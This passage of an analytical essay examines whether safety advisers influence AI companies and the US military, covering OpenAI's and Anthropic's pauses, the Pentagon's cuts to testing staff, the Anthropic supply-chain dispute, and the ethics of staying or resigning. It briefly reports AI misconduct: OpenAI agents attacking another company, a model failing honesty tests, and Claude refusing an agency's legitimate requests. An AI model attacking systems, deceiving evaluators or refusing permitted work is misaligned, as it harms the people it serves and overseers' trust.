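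OpenAI had given more detail on 18 November. It said it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time, and that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before staff can use it and another before the public can. OpenAI trains its leading models without live access to the internet and sets teams of its strongest models to try to break out. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. Employees can also propose that the company disclose an incident, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group.

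Those reviews give safety staff more chances to object, but the statement is vague about who makes the final decision. OpenAI says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. It published the statement the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, in the same week that California sued it over about 80 incidents. The state's attorney general accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI then named four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards, and said this also supported its commitments under an accord with the White House, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

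### Why some advice succeeded

| Case | Evidence for the warning | Cost of following it | Recent incident or outside pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment's computing power, 2023–24 | Arguments about future systems | A large share of scarce chips | Little | OpenAI refused many requests and broke up the team |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' unease | A short delay | None known | OpenAI launched, then withdrew the update |
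| OpenAI's open model, July 2025 | No published test failure, but the release was irreversible | About three weeks | A rival's launch favoured speed | OpenAI delayed |
| Adult mode, 2025–26 | Faulty age checks and experts' objections | Lost subscriptions and use | Unhappy investors and bad publicity | OpenAI postponed it, then shelved it |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, February 2026 | Long-standing concern about catastrophe | Possibly falling behind rivals | Competition favoured loosening | Anthropic dropped the pledge |
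| Mythos Preview training, February 2026 | Strange behaviour that staff could inspect | Three days of training | None known | Anthropic reversed the training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Failed tests, including of honesty | The October launch | Hugging Face attack and political pressure | OpenAI shelved the model |

Good evidence seems to make companies much more likely to follow safety advice. The GPT-4o testers and the GPT-6.1 researchers both warned OpenAI about how a model behaved, but only the researchers could point to tests the model had failed. Between the two cases, though, OpenAI had also promised to take such warnings more seriously, and its agents had attacked another company. Any of these changes might explain the different outcomes. The adult mode case suggests that evidence isn't always enough, since OpenAI kept the plan for about two months after its own council objected.

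Companies may also override advice that requires little of them, as the GPT-4o update shows. They do seem much less likely to follow advice that requires a lot. None of these companies has agreed to an open-ended halt, and the two most demanding requests, for a fifth of OpenAI's computing power and for a binding promise to pause, both failed. Those requests also required the company to commit itself years ahead. It is easier to persuade an owner to give up one launch when he has a failed test in front of him than to give up an unknown number of later launches.

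Companies may also be more likely to follow safety advice when they can't undo a mistake. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within days, so launching the update seemed low-risk. It couldn't recall an open model after release, and it delayed releasing one even though it had announced no failed test. An adviser whose warning is uncertain should therefore have more influence if she shows that the decision is irreversible or suggests a reversible alternative.

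Anthropic made its decisions on Mythos Preview months before it disclosed any break-in, so a company can make small corrections without a public incident. OpenAI's long pauses all came after the Hugging Face attack. The attack probably made OpenAI willing to give up more for safety, and its researchers then had plenty of proposals ready. Both mattered, because OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a few extra restrictions if the attack hadn't happened, and it might not have known that anything was wrong with the model if its researchers hadn't tested it.

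The effect of outside pressure is harder to assess because the pressure often coincides with an incident. California sued seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the lawsuit can't explain that decision, but the White House meeting might have contributed to it. Competition is also outside pressure, and Anthropic gave it as a reason for dropping its pledge, so advisers can't count on outside pressure to support them.

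### The cases nobody hears about

Publicly known cases are a poor guide to how often companies follow safety advice. Suppose a company receives 100 serious warnings, follows 70 and overrides 30. Following a warning usually leads to a slightly later launch or a repaired test, so the public might hear about two of the 70. Overriding one can lead to a scandal or an angry resignation, so the public might hear about six of the 30. Three-quarters of the known cases would then be overrides, even though the company followed most of the warnings.

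Since the Hugging Face attack, the skew has probably begun to run the other way as well, because OpenAI and Anthropic now have good reason to publicise their pauses. Both have regulators and customers to reassure, and Anthropic also has shareholders. Anthropic did not reveal the February rollback until months after it happened. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee has testified that the committee twice asked for a delay, but has not said which models were involved. There may be many more such cases that no company has yet had a reason to mention.

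The known cases also make advisers seem right more often than they are. When a company ignores a warning and nothing goes wrong, it rarely makes the news. If OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about ten updates and nine had been harmless, the public would still have heard only about GPT-4o. Companies could correct this by publishing every formal objection after a year or two, along with how they responded and what happened next. The list would embarrass both managers who ignored good advice and advisers who often raised false alarms.

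## How much weight do safety advisers carry in military AI?

Military safety advisers leave even less of a public record than those in companies, because many of the systems they work on are secret. The fullest account of their position in the United States is *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report covers the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

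### Three people for the whole department

The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. A year later it added six tenets on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring, and in 2022 it turned them into a plan with 64 pieces of work. A central AI office writes the guidance, and the army, the navy and the department's other components carry it out with their own staff. The central office's Responsible AI Division tests and monitors systems, but its officials told GAO that its task was to speed up the use of AI by building trust in it.

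A 2023 memo allowed the division ten posts. Military Times, citing GAO's findings, reported that the division had filled three by February 2026 and that 29 of the 64 pieces of work were still incomplete that April. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the other seven posts during a reorganisation. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, or 126 for each filled post.

The council where the components discuss their problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division had been busy with guidance on generative AI and with risk management for the whole government. That is also safety work, so the division seems to have had too few people to do it and hold council meetings. The gap began before Pete Hegseth became Defense Secretary in January 2025, so his policies can't have caused all of it.

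GAO also asked ten components about one AI project each. Officials had identified risks in using the system in the field for six projects, and said the system's requirements didn't match the tenets for four, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three components didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to represent the other 368.

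Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction. An adviser can remind a programme manager of them but can't make the manager comply. GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

### Fewer testers and a hurry to deploy

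The department also has an office that oversees how the armed services test major weapons in realistic conditions. In 2025 Hegseth cut it from 94 people to 46. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly, according to Military Times. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

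The 48 lost posts can't account for the whole saving, since each would have to cost over $6 million. Most of it presumably comes from contractors, because Hegseth ended their support for the office within seven days. The loss of expertise may therefore be larger than one would expect from the staff numbers. The armed services still have their own testers, but those testers work for the organisations that want the weapons.

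In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth went further and said the department would treat barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He set up a team that can waive any requirement not set by law and take other delays to the deputy secretary. He also told the department's new AI chief, Cameron Stanley, to report on the speed of deployment at least once a month. A tester who asks for three more weeks now makes the reported speed worse, and the new team has the job of removing the delay.

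Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that the danger of moving too slowly will "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". People can die if delay leaves soldiers without a tool that would have warned them of an attack. But how these risks compare depends on the system. A program that schedules truck repairs can be wrong fairly often and still be worth having early, while one that picks out targets can kill the wrong people. A general order to remove barriers doesn't distinguish between them. It might not even get AI into use faster, because soldiers may refuse to rely on a tool that nobody has tested properly.

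The department also changed what "responsible AI" means. Its January strategy says the term requires models free from supplier usage rules that might limit lawful military work. Although advisers could once cite responsible AI to ask for limits on a system, purchasing officials can now cite it to reject a model because it has such rules.

Reorganisation has moved the advisers further from the top. Until August 2025 the head of the AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary. The office now sits under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, whose organisation also houses the team that removes barriers. In November 2026 the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. The new name changes no regulation, and Stanley said existing programmes would continue without interruption. But Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger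 after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now named only two leaders. Spokespeople wouldn't confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for combining intelligence and directing forces, so someone who finds a fault in it may not know who can order a repair.

### Lost staff, and what followed

The most serious claims of harm concern the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff advise commanders on how to avoid killing civilians. The department cut the centre's staff from 40 to nine in early 2025, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, which relays reporting by The Intercept. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has one of these specialists left. Wes Bryant, who used to lead the centre's assessments of civilian harm, said it had "little to no influence"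 on operations.

The remaining staff said they weren't allowed to investigate incidents such as the bombing of a school in Minab, which killed 120 children on the first day of the war with Iran. A defence official argued that Maven now gives civilians a "better layer of protection".

These reports are good evidence that the centre lost most of its capacity, and fairly good evidence that it lost its influence. They don't show that the cuts caused the deaths at Minab, which might have happened with all 40 people in place. To find out whether they did, an investigator would need to know how the military chose the target, what the specialists would have noticed, and whether the commander would have listened. The official's claim about Maven is just as hard to check. The department has made it difficult to learn whether it needed the specialists, because it has kept them from investigating.

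The evidence about testing and responsible AI is similar. Officials from four components told GAO that during the council's long break they ran into problems that working together would have helped with. That is a loss, but nobody has publicly named an AI weapon that turned out worse because an adviser was missing.

It may also be too early to tell. Suppose the test office used to examine 40 systems a year and find a dangerous fault in two. If it now examines 20, it will miss about one dangerous fault a year, and the faulty weapon might be in service for several years before it kills anyone. Two years without an accident would be very weak evidence that the cut was safe.

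### Anthropic's two limits

A company that sells AI to the military can set conditions on its use. Anthropic tried this with Claude, and the dispute that followed is unusually well documented because it went to court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the history.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser rules than the public product. The rules allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The department didn't treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to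 $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's website for AI tools. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Michael. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very serious. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to cover, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

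The department objected mainly to a supplier having a say. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The Pentagon had also said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

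Michael gave a more practical reason on CNBC in November. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which is what many defence contractors do. Those restrictions are much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account. His underlying worry is still reasonable, because a commander can't plan around software that might refuse an order halfway through an operation, and voters can't remove a chief executive who withholds a weapon the way they can remove a president who misuses one. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

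### The sanction and the courts

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The California judge, Rita Lin, pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

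On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. But government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude on work for other customers, and even to write the department's software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

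The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law the department used | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the department unlawfully punish speech? | Yes | No |
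| Result | Struck down | Upheld by two judges to one |

Lin found that the department had wanted to make an example of a critic. The department had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and it kept negotiating with the company after announcing the sanction.

The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malice.

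Neither piece of evidence is very strong. The refusals apparently happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of the model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Amodei has said that the company never objected to any particular operation. But if a model has refused one agency's legitimate requests, there is some reason to worry that it might refuse another's.

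The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. But the majority thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By that standard, almost any AI supplier could count as a risk if the department disliked its rules.

Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Until the court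 agrees to rehear the case, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that the ruling would discourage other developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They are probably right about companies that depend on military sales. A safety adviser at such a company who proposes a limit on use must now persuade an owner who has seen what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic could afford the fight. It claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports.

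### Who set the limits, and what they changed

Anthropic's executives negotiated the limits. According to the court's account, Amodei and the head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended the February meeting. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic had based its proposals on its understanding of "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes. That knowledge must have come largely from researchers and testers, so they probably shaped the argument about weapons. The limit on surveillance depended more on law and on what Amodei thinks a democracy should allow.

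It's much less clear that the staff had any influence on his decision. Amodei had published long essays on both dangers, and he might well have refused without any advice. He may also have expected some employees to leave if he gave in, which would have given them influence even if none of them raised the issue with him.

Anthropic was itself in the position of an adviser to the department. If the department truly had no plans to use Claude for autonomous killing or mass surveillance, Anthropic's limits on those uses did not change any operations while they were in force. They could have mattered later, under different officials or in a more desperate war.

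Xunzi's ministers had power over a ruler who couldn't manage without them, but Hegseth could replace Anthropic. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the department had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Replacing Anthropic took time, though, and the military reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks failed. A supplier with a unique product also has some bargaining power even after an official ban. In August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's model with exceptional hacking skills.

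### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of Trump's order. It let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and would protect them partly through engineering. It said its models would run on cloud servers with safeguards it controlled, and its employees with security clearances would stay involved.

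The contract language that OpenAI published was weaker than this description. It barred the models from directing autonomous weapons only where the law or the department's own policy already required human control. Critics inside and outside the company also thought it left room for surveillance of Americans. Within days Altman admitted OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and OpenAI and the department added an explicit ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

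The first version shows what OpenAI had been willing to sign, so the objections almost certainly changed the wording. It is harder to say whose objections mattered, because both employees and customers were unhappy, and Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude after the sanction. The change also required little of the department if it had no plans for such surveillance. The ban covers only intentional use, so it does little to address Amodei's worry that a model might collect more than its user meant it to.

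On 13 March employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in support of Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The brief put on record that staff at two competitors supported a company their employers were helping to replace. OpenAI had already revised its contract by then, so the brief can't have caused the revision, and it didn't win the case in the appeals court.

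### Google's pledge after Project Maven

Google's employees had achieved much more in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone video and was an early version of today's system. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. Some resigned. In June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that broke international norms, though it said it would still work with the military in other areas.

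Google had been carrying out the contract and hoped for more such work, so the protest clearly changed what it did. But most of the signatories were ordinary engineers, not safety advisers. They acted together, and Google would have struggled to replace them. Pichai and other executives wrote the principles, which promised less than the letter had asked for.

In February 2025, Google removed its pledge against weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. That December, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with a version of Google's Gemini, and by May 2026 it had cleared Google's models for classified systems.

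Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a company that specialises in government data, built the current system, and the military has been spending more and more on it. The protest kept Google out of this kind of work for about seven years but doesn't seem to have stopped the Pentagon from doing it. It may have delayed the system or affected its quality. Executives can also drop a pledge when they change their minds, unless the people who demanded it are still there and willing to fight.

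### After the system becomes classified

Once a model enters a classified network, its maker's safety staff can see very little of what it does. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two limits and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and its monitor couldn't block anything.

The military's own advisers can see how it uses a model, but they often don't understand the model itself. An Air Force official told GAO that suppliers don't reveal enough about their models' data and design, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A Marine Corps official said the department's responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems. Company engineers understand the model but often can't see how the military uses it. A few engineers with security clearances could do both,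 so that part of OpenAI's agreement may be more useful than its wording on weapons. They would still depend on the department to show them the failures.

Company staff have the most influence before delivery. They can train the model to indicate when its answers are uncertain, test it on tasks like those the military has in mind, and tell the customer plainly where it fails. They get another chance with each new version. The appeals court treated Anthropic's control over training as a source of risk, but that control also lets safety researchers improve systems they will never see in use.

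Advisers inside the military can change what the department asks suppliers for. Suppose a program marks 1,000 objects a day as enemy vehicles and gets 50 wrong. Its confidence is low for 60 of the 1,000, including 30 of the errors. If the contract requires the program to show its confidence and send those 60 to an analyst, the analyst could catch 30 of the 50 errors by checking only 6% of the objects. This requires the commander to give up very little and doesn't give any supplier a veto.

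Such a requirement would help most if it were written before the department signs the contract, because changing a finished system costs more and takes longer, but someone has to be there to suggest it. In GAO's survey, officials said that better access to people who knew the department's guidelines would help them use AI responsibly, and the office meant to spread that knowledge had three people.

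## Does staying inside restrain the owner or lend it cover?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and carry on without that customer. An adviser who thinks her employer's plans are dangerous has a similar choice, but with her own job at stake. If she stays, she may restrain the owner, as Seneca tried to restrain Nero. She may also lend him her skill and good name. In More's *Utopia*, Hythloday expected a court to use an honest man in this way.

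### The argument for staying

Advisers who stay usually argue that anyone who replaced them would care less about safety, that their access lets them reduce harm, and that their influence will grow as the owner comes to trust them. All of this can be true, but only under certain conditions.

The claim about the replacement assumes that the owner would fill the post, that the next person would do the job worse, and that the job carries enough influence for the difference to matter. Suppose a researcher's work lowers the chance of a serious accident by 3 percentage points, and her likely successor's would lower it by 2. Her staying then reduces the chance by 1 point, not 3. The same reasoning applies to any harm she does. If the company uses her reputation to reassure regulators, and her successor's would work nearly as well, leaving quietly removes very little of that cover.

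People also use the replacement argument to excuse harmful work, on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, calls this version weak. A company probably offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, and companies that hire quickly at high salaries seem to be short of talent, so an extra recruit means more work gets done. If that's right, a talented person does more good in a safety job than her replacement would, and more harm in a job that speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

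Access reduces harm only when the adviser sees the evidence in time and the owner hasn't yet risked his position on the decision. She should also consider what she could do elsewhere. AI companies can give a safety researcher stronger models, more computing power and experienced colleagues, but 80,000 Hours lists government institutes, nonprofits and universities where she could do similar work with less risk of adding to the danger.

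The owner's trust helps an adviser only if he trusts her for being right. If he trusts her because she seldom disagrees, she will lose his trust as soon as she objects. Waiting to object may also gain her nothing. Suppose an objection has a 30% chance of success today, and a year of agreeable behaviour would raise that to 40%. If there is a 25% chance that a reorganisation will have moved her by then, her chance of success next year is 0.75 × 0.4, which is still 30%, and the practice she dislikes will have gone on for another year.

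### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War talked themselves into waiting. Thomson had worked on East Asia in the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. He wrote that an official's most valued possession was his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections, and that the most damaging thing colleagues could whisper about an official was that he was losing it. In Thomson's account, officials gave way on the present issue so that they could be useful on a later one. They also avoided resigning, because they would have no effectiveness outside the government.

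Staying silent to save influence for a more important issue is a trap because one may always be coming, and each silence makes the next easier to justify. Thomson noticed that even rich and famous officials near the end of their careers stayed silent, though they had little to lose.

Officials who did speak up faced a gentler obstacle, which Thomson called the "domestication of dissenters". When Under Secretary of State George Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and invited him to make his case each time the government considered escalating the war. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and let the others feel that they had heard both sides, and the escalation went ahead. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits that he enjoyed being called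 his own boss's "favorite dove".

The White House also used its doubters for public relations. A colleague of Thomson's who had worked on Indochina since 1954 spent three-quarters of his working time answering letters from important critics and meeting delegations of Quakers and academics. He was ordered to keep such people away from the busy officials who made policy. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

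In 1961 Ball told President Kennedy that the US would have 300,000 men in Vietnam within five years, and Kennedy called him crazy, according to American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007). By the end of 1966 there were about 385,000. But Ball didn't press the point again while Kennedy was alive, and his later arguments didn't stop Johnson from sending the troops. Thomson concedes that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner. That is possible, but it is also a convenient belief for everyone involved, since no outcome of the war could have disproved it.

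Robert McNamara, Johnson's Secretary of Defense, is a harder case for those who defend staying. By 1967 he no longer believed that the US could win, yet he stayed in office and kept defending the war, according to Carnegie Council's *Lessons in Disaster* (2009). He later said he had kept quiet out of respect for Johnson. But he was still silent when he was running the World Bank and Richard Nixon was president, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2021). By then he had no influence in the Pentagon to protect and no duty to support Johnson's policy, so neither of the usual reasons for silence applied.

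Thomson's account of people who stayed and failed is incomplete, though. He and Ball both left in 1966, and the war went on for years, so leaving quietly seems to have had no more influence than staying. Officials who objected in public suffered heavily for it. The Los Angeles Times (1998) contrasts Ball, whose private dissent people in Washington accepted, with Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war. The *Washington Post* didn't invite Ellsberg to its celebration of the leak 25 years later.

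### Voice, exit and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the two responses their standard names in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organisation getting worse can use voice, which means complaining or trying to change it from within, or exit, which means leaving. He saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would also have complained most effectively. Loyalty keeps some of them there for a while, which gives voice time to work.

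But an adviser's voice also depends on her being able to leave, because an owner listens more to someone who might. Hirschman used this to explain what went wrong for Thomson's dissenters. A man who accepts the role of official devil's advocate has in effect promised to stay. His colleagues can predict his objections and discount them, and he has given up his strongest threat, which is to resign. So an adviser probably has the most influence when the owner can see that she is able to leave but would prefer to stay.

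Hirschman also noticed that nobody can fully exit from some harms. Parents who move their child out of a bad state school still live in a town full of badly educated people, and an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. Likewise, an AI researcher who fears a worldwide catastrophe would be just as exposed to it after quitting, which gives her a real reason to stay and fight. Hirschman saw that people could easily abuse this argument. The more dangerous an organisation becomes, the more important it seems that some sensible people remain inside, so an adviser who reasons this way will find the strongest case for staying at the company she should most want to leave.

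*Taking Voice Seriously* recounts the political theorist Brian Barry's 1974 objection that Hirschman had merged two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak. McNamara stayed and kept quiet in public, while some of the AI researchers below left and spoke. Barry was right, and his distinction matters for safety advisers because they often compare staying with leaving when the more important question is whether they will speak.

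### Lesser evils and degrees of complicity

Hannah Arendt, a philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, objected to the idea of staying to prevent something worse. Her 1964 essay "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship" discusses German officials who said after the war that only those who kept their posts could have softened the regime's policies. Arendt answered that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil. She thought the Nazi government had used this deliberately by introducing its measures against the Jews in stages. At each stage people cooperated because refusing might make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

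She conceded that the officials' argument might have made sense if they had tried to overthrow Hitler early on. She also rejected the excuse that they had merely obeyed, because an adult who carries out a government's orders is supporting it, and no ruler can manage without such support. The people she admired asked whether they could live with themselves after doing certain things, and refused if they couldn't. They didn't calculate the consequences.

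Arendt, however, was writing about a government whose purpose was evil. The leaders of AI companies mostly want to avoid a catastrophe, and several have said so publicly. Refusing to take part also doesn't always free a person of responsibility for harm. If Bob Peurifoy had left Sandia because nuclear weapons are terrible, the bombs would have stayed on the aircraft with their old switches.

Her point about forgetting is still useful, because people who make a series of compromises tend to compare each one with the last. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because it had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate should compare the 2026 policy with that promise. If they compare it only with what competitors do, they may never notice how much their own position has changed.

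Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin take a less absolute view in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the helper knew, how freely she acted, how much her help contributed, and whether she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Someone who plans a wrong with others is a partner in it, someone who knowingly looks away contributes less, and someone who only works nearby may contribute nothing.

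Lepora and Goodin also hold that being complicit can be the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, militias that had carried out the killing controlled refugee camps in Zaire and took some of the food. Aid workers who stayed kept refugees alive but also fed the killers. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left late that year, while other agencies stayed. Lepora and Goodin argue that those who stayed were complicit to some degree, but that the good they did could outweigh the wrong, and that they should have openly considered both.

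At an AI company, these tests separate jobs that look similar from outside. A pretraining researcher contributes directly to the model's capabilities. A tester who looks for dangerous behaviour contributes much less to the danger and doesn't share any wish to ignore it. But if managers quote her tests to justify a release she opposed, her contribution grows even though her work hasn't changed. Grading also lets almost everyone in a company of several thousand people conclude that their own share is small, a weakness Arendt would have spotted.

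### The dispute over safety jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours recommend some jobs at leading AI companies and warn against most of the others. They think safety research, security against theft, and work on release policies can be among the best ways to reduce the risk, even at a company that makes things more dangerous overall. They advise against jobs that mainly speed up progress or help the business, unless the applicant trusts the leadership a great deal. They also advise against taking a job mainly in the hope of changing the company's culture.

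The guide acknowledges that high pay and shares earned only by staying make it hard for people who accept to leave, and that their colleagues' opinions influence their own. A footnote also discloses that a co-founder of the charity's largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. A reader might want a second opinion because of this connection, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

Critics of Anthropic say its founders meant to gain time for safety while they were at OpenAI, but instead left less of it. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of his future Anthropic co-founders wrote the 2020 research showing that language models improve predictably as they grow. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI*, her history of OpenAI, that some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, while Amodei wanted to build the largest model possible straight away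 and hold back its release, to give OpenAI time to make it safe before rivals caught up. Within months OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, and researchers at other companies were asking their managers for the resources to build something similar.

Amodei's team believed that someone else would soon have built such models anyway. They may have been right that it would happen eventually, but Hao found that Google and other large companies didn't spend heavily on the idea until after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If rivals would have built them two years later, the founders' influence removed two years in which people could have prepared.

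A better answer to the criticism is that the founders' later conduct changed how the whole industry behaves. According to a 2024 guide from 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's 2023 policy on dangerous capabilities seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. That point is weaker now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. The criticism is most useful as a warning about the plan to speed up now in order to be careful later. It is less relevant to whether a safety researcher should join today, since she can't undo what happened in 2020.

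Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, goes further and argues that even the safety researchers do more harm than good. He gives four reasons:

- Safety methods can't keep up with the complexity of the systems that other engineers are building.
- Research on safety also makes products more useful, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them.
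- Under competition, managers can move safety staff to product work, and those who refuse may lose their jobs.
- A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

There is good evidence that safety and usefulness overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and helped make ChatGPT a product. 80,000 Hours guess that much of this research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledge that experts disagree about which parts do. The cases from 2026 support both sides. Staff inside OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests of honesty, which outsiders couldn't have discovered because they had never seen the model. Finding these faults presumably also helped OpenAI sell the model's successor seven weeks later.

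A commenter replied to Ellen's point about publicity that if a careful researcher turns down the job, a less careful one will take it, and the company will advertise its safety team just the same. This is hard to refute for one person deciding alone, but Ellen was thinking of a whole community. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending these jobs, and hundreds of people refused them for a stated reason, there would be too few replacements for the commenter's argument to hold, and companies would find it much harder to hire and to look responsible. Mass refusal would also remove most of the people who now notice faults, so the plan works only if refusal slows the companies down.

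Joe Carlsmith makes the strongest case for joining because he concedes so much. He is a philosopher who moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its AI model Claude. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks no company has an adequate plan, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence now. But he treats whether a company does good and whether his own work there does good as separate questions. He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though with less confidence than he would like, and he thinks some people could be right to work there even if it didn't.

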